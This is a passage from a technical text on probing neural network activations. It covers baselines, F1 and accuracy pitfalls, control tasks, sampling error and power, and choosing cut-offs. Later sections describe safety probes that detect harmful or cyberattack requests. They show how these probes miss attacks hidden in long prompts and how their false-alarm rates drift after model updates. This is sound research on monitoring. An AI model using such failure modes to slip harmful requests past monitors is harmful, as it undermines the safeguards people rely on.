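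$$\mathrm{F1} = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

*The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula and shows that the best accuracy of a constant observer is the larger of $p$ and $1 - p$. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier with no information gets its highest expected F1 by always answering yes, whatever the base rate. If it answers yes to a random share $q$ of the inputs, its expected F1 is $2pq/(p+q)$, which rises with $q$ up to $q = 1$.

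| Property | Base rate | Accuracy, best constant observer | Test accuracy, linear observer | F1, constant yes | Test F1, linear observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material advantage | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.864 | 0.86 |
| White in check | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.95 | 0.090 | 0.09 |
| Too little material to win | 0.0006 | 0.9994 | 0.99 | 0.0012 | 0.0014 |

The linear observers are not usefully better than the constant ones. For material advantage, their accuracy is about one percentage point higher, though because of rounding the difference could be anywhere between zero and two points. For check, the two kinds of observer have the same accuracy and F1 to the precision Allen reports. For the third property, the linear observer has a slightly higher F1, but its accuracy is, if anything, lower.

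This also removes the support for the two neurons. An observer that ignored both and always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.864. Even if the true base rate were 0.755, the lowest value that rounds to 0.76, its F1 would be just above 0.860. Definition 2.1 doesn't exclude a silhouette with no positions, from which an observer must answer without information. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that the Dutch Draw baselines, including the two formulas above, are optimal among classifiers that ignore their inputs. The empty silhouette therefore meets the definition of denoting material advantage with threshold 0.86, as each of the two neurons is supposed to.

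The firing shares make the problem worse for anyone using and-gates. A neuron that fires on 71.6 percent of boards for reasons entirely unrelated to material would have an expected F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.76 \times 0.716}{0.76 + 0.716} \approx 0.74$$

Half of the network's neurons fire at least that often, so they would score 0.74 or more for material advantage even if they were unrelated to it.

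The two neurons may still track material, but the published F1 can't distinguish a neuron that does from one that doesn't, and Allen gives no accuracy for them. A simple improvement would be to calculate F1 for the opposite label, which has a base rate of 0.24. Always predicting yes would score only 0.39, so a neuron with information about material would have plenty of room to do better.

### Accuracy and F1 that cannot both be right

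The results table has another problem, which affects the training figures. Let $e$ be the share of boards that an observer gets wrong. At most $e$ of all boards can be missed positives, so the share of true positives is at least $p - e$. F1 equals $2\,\mathrm{TP}/(2\,\mathrm{TP} + e)$, where TP is the share of true positives, and therefore

$$\mathrm{F1} \ge \frac{2(p-e)}{2p - e}$$

The convolutional observer for material advantage has a training accuracy of 0.99, so $e$ is 0.01. With $p = 0.76$, its F1 must be at least 0.99, but the table gives 0.87. For check, the same calculation gives an F1 of at least 0.88, or 0.81 with worst-case rounding, but the table gives 0.16. If the training boards have roughly the published base rates, the accuracy and F1 columns can't both have been computed from the same answers to the same boards.

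The test figures don't contradict each other in this way, but a conclusion based only on Allen's F1 scores is less secure than one based on test accuracy.

### The evidence from the nonlinear observers

For material advantage, the MLP and the convolutional network each have a test accuracy of 0.81, five points above the constant observer, and make about a fifth fewer errors. Chance can't explain this gap, because the standard error would be only about 0.3 points even with 20,000 test boards, far fewer than Allen had available. The convolutional observer was also much less accurate on test boards than on training boards, which suggests that the test set contained boards it hadn't memorised. So the 384 activations together denote material advantage for a nonlinear observer at an accuracy threshold of 0.80, which the constant observer doesn't reach.

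The convolutional observer also has a better F1 than the constant on both rare properties. For check, it is 0.15 against 0.090. If that F1 and the accuracy of 0.95 describe the same answers, the observer finds only about one check in ten, so this is weak denotation at best. For too little material to win, the F1 is 0.131 against 0.0012, but the property applies to so few boards that the figure is unstable, and the F1 on the training boards was less than half as high. The chess results can't show why a stronger observer finds more, or whether the improvement comes from the activations or from the observer.

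It would also help to know how well an observer could do with the board itself. For material, the answer follows from Allen's encoding. Let $X_{s,j}$ be the number at square $s$ in the layer for piece type $j$, and let $v_j$ be the value of that piece, which is 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen and 0 for a king. Then

$$\text{white's material} - \text{black's material} = \sum_j v_j \sum_s X_{s,j}$$

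The material balance is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear observer given the board can be right every time. A linear observer given the object model's activations is right 77 percent of the time. The network's layers have made material harder for a linear observer to read than it was in the input. The activations retain some information about material, but the experiment provides no evidence that the network computed which side is ahead.

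### The same properties in AlphaZero

In a second study from 2021, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for material and check in a far stronger network, with controls that address most of these difficulties. The network was the one inside DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It has 20 blocks of layers, with 16,384 activations at the end of each. They used linear observers with a penalty on the weights, which forces an observer to rely on a small part of the activations.

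For yes-or-no properties such as check, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of boards with and without the property. They rescaled accuracy to $2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, so that an observer that always gives the same answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For numerical quantities such as the difference in material, they used $r^2$, which is also 0 for an observer that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one. As controls, they trained the same kind of observer on the raw board, and also trained it to predict random numbers instead of the real labels.

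Observers could predict each player's piece count from any layer, from the raw board and even from an untrained network, so their success isn't evidence of what AlphaZero learned. They could predict the difference between the two players' counts only after training, and more accurately from deeper layers. This is consistent with the formula above, because the formula uses the numbers for every square and the penalty prevents an observer from using so many. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the trained network encodes the difference compactly in its later layers, which is much closer to what Allen wanted to show about two neurons. The accuracy for check also rose over the first few layers, as one would expect if the network works out possible moves step by step.

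Balancing the data has since become a common precaution. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a chess transformer that imitates players at 11 skill levels, and trains separate linear probes for 172 chess concepts. For each concept, it collects up to 5,000 boards with the concept and 5,000 without, cuts the larger group to match the smaller, and keeps 20 percent for testing. A constant observer then has an accuracy of about 0.5 for every concept, so scores for rare and common concepts are comparable.

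Setting a baseline score for no information doesn't determine how much higher a score must be for a concept to count as present. McGrath and colleagues write that there is "no clear line" between an $r^2$ of 0 and an $r^2$ of 1 at which a concept is definitely present or absent.

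## How high the threshold has to be

A score means little without a baseline. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. An accuracy of 0.88 would be poor for "white is in check" on Allen's boards, where always answering no gets 0.95, but good for a property that half of the inputs have. A useful threshold is higher than what an observer could score without the trained network's activations. Researchers estimate that score by removing the activations, the real labels, the training, or the whole object model from the experiment.

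### Constant answers and shuffled labels

Beating a constant observer rules out a score that comes only from the base rate, like the F1 of Allen's two chess neurons. Some measures, such as balanced accuracy, have this comparison built in, because a constant observer scores 0.5 at any base rate. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) use balanced accuracy in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* to score probes that predict, for example, whether a character in a story acted intentionally. An observer could beat 0.5 just by recognising familiar plots, so for stories built from templates, they train on seven types of scenario and test on the eighth.

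Another comparison keeps the activations and the observer but shuffles the labels among the inputs. This removes any real connection between activations and labels without changing the base rate or the number of examples. The training score then measures how much the observer can memorise, and the test score should be at chance. If the test score is higher, something in the procedure, such as reporting the best of thirty layers, is inflating it.

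A plain shuffle sets a low threshold, because it also removes connections that have nothing to do with the property of interest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with one such connection. Its probes use activations from a language model's written reasoning to predict whether copying those activations into another run of the model, called a patch, will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting where in the reasoning the activations come from.

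Suppose that half of the patches are early and succeed 80 percent of the time, and the other half are late and succeed 20 percent of the time. An observer that only distinguishes early from late has an AUROC of 0.80. If the researcher shuffles all the labels, the AUROC falls to 0.5, and the difference of 0.30 looks like evidence that the observer detects success. If the researcher shuffles labels only among patches from the same place in the reasoning, the success rate at each place stays the same, so the observer still has an AUROC of 0.80 and the difference is zero.

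The paper's real probes beat this restricted shuffle in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must be detecting something besides position in the reasoning. The method works for any unwanted property, but only if the researcher has thought of it and recorded it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses a different shortcut. Observers could predict a word's part of speech from a language network's activations with over 97 percent accuracy. But many words nearly always have the same part of speech. An observer could identify a word from the activations and apply the label it had learned for that word in training, such as "article" for "the". It would then score well even if the network had represented nothing about grammar.

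A control task measures this ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used for parts of speech, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. "The" might always count as a plural noun, for example. The only way to do well on the test data is to identify each word and remember its tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

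$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{control}}$$

The object model was ELMo, a network whose activations many language systems used at the time. These are the results for its first layer, in percent:

| Observer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

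The large MLP scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear observer on the real task, but it can also memorise most of a random dictionary, so its small advantage isn't evidence that the linear observer misses grammatical information. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP with one hidden layer did slightly better with random labels (93.0 percent) than with real ones (92.3 percent). The usual way to limit such observers was dropout, which switches off random activations during training, but it didn't reliably help.

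Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear observer identifies parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 percent against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps an observer to memorise.

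This explanation raises an objection to control tasks, which are supposed to measure the observer alone because random tags can't be in the activations. If some activations make words easier to identify, they also make any dictionary of random tags easier to learn, so the control score depends on the activations too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found this problem with a probe that prompts the language model. The probe scored 74.48 percent on the control task, only 19.80 points less than on the real one. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

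*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is also too unlike the real one. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its random tag never changes. The best observer for the control task is a pure memoriser, while the best observer for parts of speech has to use the context. (*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly an observer can encode the labels instead.)

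Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for a probe's accuracy, but they overstate what it shows when they write that, if it is high, "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". On the recipes and football reports from earlier, an observer that detects only cooking words has an accuracy of 1 for "is about cooking". With random labels for each text, its accuracy on new texts would be about 0.5. The selectivity is the difference between these accuracies, about 0.5, which is the maximum for a yes-or-no property with balanced data, even though the observer detects vocabulary rather than topic.

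Control tasks also need inputs that recur in the test data. A memorised tag helps on test data because the same words appear in new sentences. Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, and chess boards pose the same problem. Most test boards are new, so an observer that has memorised random labels for the training boards will score at chance, and every observer will look selective. A researcher could instead assign a random label to each square the white king might occupy, but would have to guess which feature an observer is likely to use to memorise labels.

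### The same network with random weights

An untrained network of the same design also turns each input into activations. An observer that reads these activations can use whatever information the design passes on from the input, but nothing that the trained network has learned.

Zhang and Bowman (2018) found in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* that this baseline can be strong. They trained recurrent networks on several language tasks, then trained MLP classifiers on the networks' activations to predict each word's part of speech or one of 1,327 finer categories that describe how the word combines with its neighbours. The classifier for an untrained network was 3 percentage points less accurate than the one for the best trained network on parts of speech, and 8 points less accurate on the finer categories.

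The result changed when the observers had only 1 percent of the labelled sentences. The untrained network then scored below all the trained ones, and below a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag. The best trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer categories.

Random weights scramble the input, but they don't have to destroy information. Suppose a layer multiplies the input list $x$ by a random square matrix $R$. Such a matrix almost certainly has an inverse, so any weighted sum of the input is also a weighted sum of the scrambled list:

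$$w \cdot x = (R^{-\top}w)\cdot(Rx)$$

A linear observer with enough data can find these new weights. In a recurrent network, the activations also contain information about neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman trained observers to identify those neighbours and found that they did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. Zhang and Bowman conclude that observers with plenty of labelled data had memorised combinations of words and their tags, which observers with little data couldn't do.

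A score above the random-weight baseline shows that training made the property easier to read. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because it depends on how much data the observer had. When the gap is small, the trained activations still denote the property under Definition 2.1, but the random-weight network's activations do too, as with the piece counts in AlphaZero.

### A classifier on the raw input

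The remaining comparison leaves out the object model and trains a classifier directly on the input. The result depends heavily on what kind of classifier is allowed. Let $g(x)$ be the activations for an input $x$. For any observer $O$, $O(g(x))$ is itself a classifier of the input that gives the same answers. If classifiers can be arbitrarily complex, the best one is therefore at least as good as the best observer. So Belinkov treats a separate model trained to predict the property from the input as an upper bound rather than a baseline to beat.

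The baseline classifier has to be as limited as the observer. If the observer does better than a classifier of the same kind, the network's layers have helped compute the property. A linear observer of Allen's chess network got 77 percent for material, but a linear classifier of the board can get 100 percent.

That work need not come from training. Take the XOR property of two neurons $a$ and $b$, which no linear classifier can get fully right. Adding one ReLU neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ solves the problem, because

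$$\mathrm{XOR}(a, b) = a + b - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

A wide layer with random weights may well contain neurons that track the property. Researchers therefore need to compare their results with both a random-weight baseline and a raw-input baseline. Reblitz-Richardson's probe for moral content beat both.

All these scores use the same labels and measure as the constant observer's score, so a researcher can set the threshold above the highest of them. For the moral probe, the highest was the words-only classifier's 0.598. A control task uses different labels, so its score can't be used to set the threshold, but a high score is a reason to use a less flexible observer. The threshold also needs a margin above the baseline because these scores are estimates.

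### Sampling error

If an observer's true accuracy is $a$, its score on $n$ independent test inputs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For a measured accuracy of 0.80 on 100 test inputs, the standard error is 0.04, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error falls to 0.004.

Comparing an observer with a baseline on the same inputs is more precise, because only the inputs on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose the observer gets 0.83 and the baseline 0.80 on 1,000 inputs. On 60 of them only the observer is right, and on 30 only the baseline is. The difference of 0.03 has a standard error of

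$$\frac{\sqrt{60 + 30 - 30^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.009$$

and is more than three standard errors from zero. On two separate sets of 1,000 inputs, the standard error would be about 0.017 and the same difference could well be due to chance.

The AUROC of an observer with no information averages 0.5. Its variance depends on the numbers of test inputs with the property ($n_+$) and without it ($n_-$):

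$$\sigma_0^2 = \frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+n_-}$$

With 50 positive and 50 negative inputs, $\sigma_0$ is 0.058, and about one uninformative observer in twenty will score above 0.595. With 10 positive and 990 negative inputs, $\sigma_0$ is 0.092, and one in twenty will score above 0.65. The second test set is ten times as large but gives a less precise result, because only 10 of its inputs have the property.

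Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, checked how well this formula describes ordinary probing practice. They ran a complete procedure, five-fold cross-validation repeated with five random splits of the data, on pure noise, so every detection was false. When they treated the five repetitions as independent, a test that should give 5 percent false detections gave 22 to 37 percent. Using $\sigma_0$ for the average of the repetitions lowered the rate to 7 to 11 percent. This is still too high because cross-validation reuses the same labels to train several observers. Multiplying $\sigma_0$ by 1.4 brought the rate below 5 percent.

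Trying many combinations further raises the chance of a false detection. In sets of 24 uncorrected tests on noise, at least one test gave a false detection 83 to 95 percent of the time.

### When a failure to pass is informative

One observer that passes the threshold is enough for denotation, but one that fails doesn't rule denotation out. The observer may be the wrong kind, as a linear classifier is for XOR, or it may have had too little training data. The test may also be too small to detect a real effect. Hai and Li derive how large the test has to be.

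Their property is the demographic group that a sentence mentions, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". Only a share $\alpha$ of the sentences mention a group. The others are neutral and get their labels at random. The model assumes that the activations for the two groups form two bell-shaped clouds with centres $s$ standard deviations apart, and that the neutral sentences lie midway between them. The highest AUROC that any observer can then reach is

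$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max}(\alpha) = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$. The AUROC compares pairs of sentences, and the three terms are for pairs in which both, one or neither of the sentences mentions a group. For pairs of neutral sentences, the observer can only guess.

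Detecting the signal requires this AUROC to exceed 0.5 by $(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})\,\sigma_0$. Here $\delta$ is the accepted rate of false detections and $1-\gamma$ is the power, the probability of detecting a real signal. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution, for example 1.645 for a $\delta$ of 5 percent and 0.84 for a power of 80 percent. For a weak signal, the AUROC exceeds 0.5 by about $\alpha s/(2\sqrt\pi)$. With equal classes and $n$ test inputs, $\sigma_0$ is about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. Setting the two sides equal gives the detectability threshold, the smallest share of informative sentences that the test can be expected to detect:

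$$\alpha^*(n) \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

For example, with $s = 1$ and 400 test sentences, $\alpha^*$ is about 0.25. If only 10 percent of the sentences mention a group, we should expect the test to fail to detect it even if the activations distinguish the groups. The test would need about 2,600 sentences to detect it.

Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes the best possible observer. On artificial data with a known $s$, trained observers needed a share of informative sentences 2 to 2.5 times $\alpha^*$. Making up for this with more data would take roughly four to six times as many test inputs.

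Hai and Li also tested six language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence mentioned a group, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30 percent of 300 sentences did, it was between 0.67 and 0.73, not far below the predicted maximum of about 0.755. However, the estimated separations $s$ were between 8 and 40, which is too large for the weak-signal approximation to hold. With 300 sentences and $s = 10$, the approximation gives an even chance of detection at a share of 2 percent, but the full calculation gives between 5 and 6 percent. Increasing $s$ beyond 10 hardly helps.

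The scores in the mixed data are low because the dataset includes random labels, which nobody can predict, whatever the network represents. If the property were "mentions a woman", the neutral sentences would not have it, and this formula wouldn't apply. Hai and Li's distinction between an "underpowered" test and an "unbiased" model applies more generally. A failure to pass is evidence against denotation only if the same procedure, with the same amount of data, would probably have detected an effect of the size that matters.

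### Threshold and cut-off

The threshold $t$ in Definition 2.1 applies to performance over a whole test set and determines whether a silhouette denotes a property. Engineers also use "threshold" for the cut-off score above which an observer answers yes for a single input. Choosing a cut-off requires deciding which errors are worse.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how Google DeepMind made this choice for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers pick the cut-off with the lowest weighted error on validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. Since the validation data consist of short prompts of these two kinds, the cut-off minimises

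$$\frac{50 \times \text{false positive rate} + 5 \times \text{false negative rate}}{55}$$

So they would accept missing up to 10 percentage points more of the attacks to avoid one more percentage point of false alarms. They weight false alarms this heavily because attacks are very rare.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 inputs has a property, and an observer has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. Among a million inputs, 1,000 have the property and 999,000 don't:

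| | Has the property | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| No alarm | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are right, a precision of 8.7 percent. More than nine in ten alarms are false, although the observer is wrong on just 1 percent of the inputs without the property. In general, with base rate $p$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

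$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095 percent, at the same recall, for half of the alarms to be right. A balanced test set hides this problem because, with equal numbers of inputs with and without the property, the same observer has a precision of 99 percent and an accuracy of 97 percent.

The observer can still select inputs for a more careful check, because an alarm raises the probability that an input has the property from 0.1 to 8.7 percent. The Gemini researchers do this by passing the inputs their probe is uncertain about to a language model. Passing on about 8 percent of inputs gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

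### Short and long inputs

A cut-off that suits the validation data may not suit other inputs. The Gemini researchers set their cut-offs on short prompts and then tested the probes on long ones too, most of them hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A probe computes a score for each token and has to combine these into one score for the prompt. The results depended heavily on how it did this:

| How the probe combines token scores | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
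|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over a long text dilutes a short passage. If 100 tokens out of 900,000 have high scores, they carry 1/9,000 of the weight in the average. Taking the maximum score instead causes more false alarms as the text gets longer, because each token is another chance to exceed the cut-off by accident. If each token in a harmless prompt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a prompt of 1,000 tokens raises a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59 percent of the time. Taking the highest average over a short window limits both effects, and the researchers selected this design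 for further experiments.

Despite these failures, the activations for long prompts do contain information that distinguishes attacks from harmless prompts. A probe with learned weights that was also trained on long prompts missed only 1.3 percent of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2 percent of harmless long prompts. However, adding long prompts made training take 22 times as much compute.

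### Cut-offs after a model update

The cut-off can also become wrong when the inputs stay the same but the object model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports 18 tests of this on 16 updates of publicly available models. Shire and Kim trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each cut-off so that 1 percent of benign prompts would raise an alarm. They then replaced the language model with an updated version and kept the probe and cut-off unchanged.

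Such a low rate is hard to measure reliably because, with 1,000 benign prompts, only about ten lie above the cut-off, so the cut-off's position depends on very few examples. Shire and Kim therefore split the benign prompts at random 1,000 times, each time setting the cut-off on one part and measuring the false positive rate on the other, and averaged the results.

The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, which were mostly of updates from a base model to a version trained to follow instructions. It at least doubled in two of the other nine, which were mostly of updates to models that already followed instructions, and fell by more than half in one. The prompt format also differed between the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

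The AUROC hardly changed in any of the 18 tests. These are the largest rise and the largest fall in the false positive rate:

| Update | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1.01% to 15.12% | 0.396 to 0.791 | 0.9170 to 0.9112 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | to about 0.06 times its previous value | 0.738 to 0.365 | 0.9776 to 0.9733 |

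Adding the same amount to every score does not change their order, so the AUROC stays the same, but it can push many benign prompts above the cut-off. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, 1 percent of them exceed a cut-off set 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations puts 15 percent of the benign ones above that cut-off.

Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim predicted the new false positive rate by adjusting the old scores to the new mean and standard deviation. In the second group of updates, the predicted change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5 percent of 63 cases, which covered several layers of each model. Adjusting only the mean came that close in 73 percent. But in many of these cases the rate changed little. Among the 22 where it clearly moved, the full adjustment was within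 a factor of 1.5 in 17, and adjusting only the mean was in 9.

The first Mistral update shows how much the two kinds of threshold can differ. The activations of both versions denote "harmful prompt" with an AUROC threshold of 0.91. After the update, balanced accuracy at the old cut-off rises from about 0.69 to 0.82, because recall increases by more than the false positive rate. But if 1 in 1,000 prompts is harmful, the share of alarms that are correct falls from about 1 in 26 to 1 in 190.

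Monitoring the AUROC would therefore miss most of these failures. In the first group of updates, Shire and Kim compared two automatic checks across many layers. The first was based on a drop in AUROC, and it flagged only 1.9 percent of the cases in which the false positive rate had changed by at least a factor of two. The second estimated the new false positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores for stored benign prompts. It flagged 91.8 percent of those cases and correctly passed 89.8 percent of the rest.

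The repair needs no new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and moved the cut-off so that 1 percent of them scored above it. In the first group of tests, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But it doesn't always restore recall. After the first Mistral update, the probe with its new cut-off found 35 percent of the harmful prompts, compared with 40 percent before the update.

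## How powerful the observer model may be

Shire and Kim's probes were linear, like most of the observers described so far, but Definition 2.1 allows any training procedure. Whether a silhouette denotes a property therefore depends on the kind of observer the researcher chooses. In the four-input example, neurons $a$ and $b$ fully denote the XOR property for a small MLP, but logistic regression does no better than chance. A more powerful observer can succeed on more properties, but its success is weaker evidence about the object model, because the observer, rather than the object model, may have computed the property.

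### From and-gates to language models

| Observer | What a pass shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| And-gate | The neurons all fire on inputs with the property, and rarely all fire on others | Silence, or an unusually high value, may indicate the property |
| Cut-off on one neuron | A single number separates the inputs | Several neurons may carry the property jointly |
| Linear classifier | Some weighted sum of the activations separates the inputs | The property may depend on a combination such as XOR |
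| Multilayer perceptron | The activations distinguish the inputs in some way that the observer could learn | The observer may be too small or have too little data |
| Convolutional network | The same, with an observer that looks for patterns among neighbouring positions | Neighbouring positions may have nothing to do with each other |
| Language model | The activations, together with what the observer already knows, are enough for the right answer | The observer may have misread the activations or the question |

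Allen notes that the and-gate corresponds to what people intuitively look for when they inspect activations by hand, but it misses a lot. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 0.2 and 0.8 on boards without check and above 3 on boards with check. The neuron is active on every board, so the and-gate always outputs yes, while a cut-off of 2 classifies every board correctly. If the activation were instead between 1 and 2 on boards with check, below 1 on some other boards and above 2 on the rest, no single cut-off would work, but an MLP could learn the range.

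Linear observers are of particular interest because each neuron in the next layer also starts from a weighted sum of activations. If a linear observer can detect a property from one layer's activations, a single neuron in the next layer could do so with the same weights. Linear observers can still be powerful, however. With $d$ activations and a bias, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of $d+1$ inputs, unless their activations all lie on one hyperplane.

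When an MLP or a convolutional network passes and a linear observer doesn't, Allen infers that the activations capture the property but that no silhouette denotes it linearly. The claim about silhouettes follows if the linear observer read the whole network and training found its best weights, since restricting the best linear observer to a smaller silhouette can't improve it. The training condition matters in practice. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) classified the meanings of prepositions and found that the same classifier's accuracy varied by up to about 8 percent between training runs.

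The first part, that the activations "capture" the property, is true but may mean very little.

### The information argument

Let $X$ be a random input, $h$ the activations that the object model computes from it, and $Y$ the label for the property. The mutual information $I(Y;h)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $h$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A property is a set of inputs, so the input settles the label. Therefore $I(Y;X) = H(Y)$, the whole uncertainty about the label. This is 1 bit if half of the inputs have the property.
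2. The network computes $h$ from $X$ alone, and processing can't add information about the input. Therefore $I(Y;h) \le I(Y;X)$, which is called the data-processing inequality.
3. Suppose different inputs always produce different activations. Then $h$ determines $X$, and $I(Y;h) = H(Y)$.
4. An observer without any limits could work out $X$ from $h$ and then check whether $X$ has the property. It would be right every time, for every property.
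5. It would also be right for any other network that keeps inputs distinct, including one with random weights. So its success says nothing special about this network.

Pimentel and colleagues made this argument about language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. For example, an encrypted file of a photograph still determines whether the photograph shows a horse, but nobody would say that the file represents horses.

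Pimentel and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should use weak observers. As Belinkov reports, they recommend the most complex probe for estimating how much information the activations contain. This makes sense because an observer $O$ with an average log loss of $L(O)$ bits gives a lower bound:

$$I(Y;h) \ge H(Y) - L(O)$$

If half of the inputs have the property and the observer's loss is 0.3 bits, the activations contain at least 0.7 bits about it. A better observer raises this lower bound, but no observer can raise it above the true value. So the strongest observer is best for measuring information, but if step 3 holds, we already know the result of that measurement.

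Step 3 is plausible for large silhouettes. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reconstruct a text from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at one layer. It reconstructed the text closely when given the activations for all the tokens, but less well when given those for only one. The step usually fails for a single neuron. The median neuron in Allen's chess network is silent on 28 percent of boards, and no observer model that reads only this neuron can tell those boards apart.

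Step 4 is further from practice, because Definition 2.1 only counts observers that training can produce, and training has limited data. For example, the board determines whether White can force checkmate within ten moves, and so do any activations that determine the board, but an MLP trained on a few thousand labelled examples won't learn to search ten moves ahead. The argument therefore casts doubt on a result to the extent that the observer could have computed the property from the raw input, which the raw-input baseline tests.

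Pimentel and colleagues also proposed a comparison that uses information directly. A control function $c$ throws away part of the activations, and the information gain is what the discarded part added. Belinkov writes it as

$$\mathcal{G} = I(Y;h) - I(Y;c(h))$$

Suppose $c$ keeps only the identity of a word, and the property is "this word is a noun". If step 3 holds, $I(Y;h) = H(Y)$, so the gain is the uncertainty that remains about $Y$ once the word is known. This uncertainty is a fact about English, so it is the same for every network. The measured gain differs between networks because real observers don't reach the limit, and it then again measures how easy the property is to extract.

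### Measuring what a limited observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* makes the limit part of the definition. Choose a class $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted observers, such as all linear ones. The usable information is the reduction in log loss that the best observer in the class gets from reading the activations:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = \min_{O \in \mathcal{V}} L(O \text{ without } h) - \min_{O \in \mathcal{V}} L(O \text{ with } h)$$

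(Strictly, these are infima, because observers may approach the best loss without reaching it.) For the XOR property of $a$ and $b$, the usable information is 0 bits for linear observers and 1 bit for MLPs. If the next layer adds the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, as in the raw-input comparison, the usable information for linear observers also rises to 1 bit. Processing can therefore increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. The argument therefore fails at step 2, and a network's layers can, in this sense, make a property available.

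The result depends on $\mathcal{V}$, and somebody has to choose it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Voita and Titov, instead allows a powerful observer but charges for the effort of learning the property. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, and only Alice has the labels. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first $t_1$ labels at one bit each. Both then train the same observer on these, and she uses its predictions to encode the next block, up to label $t_2$. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue for $S$ blocks in total. A label to which the observer gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total is

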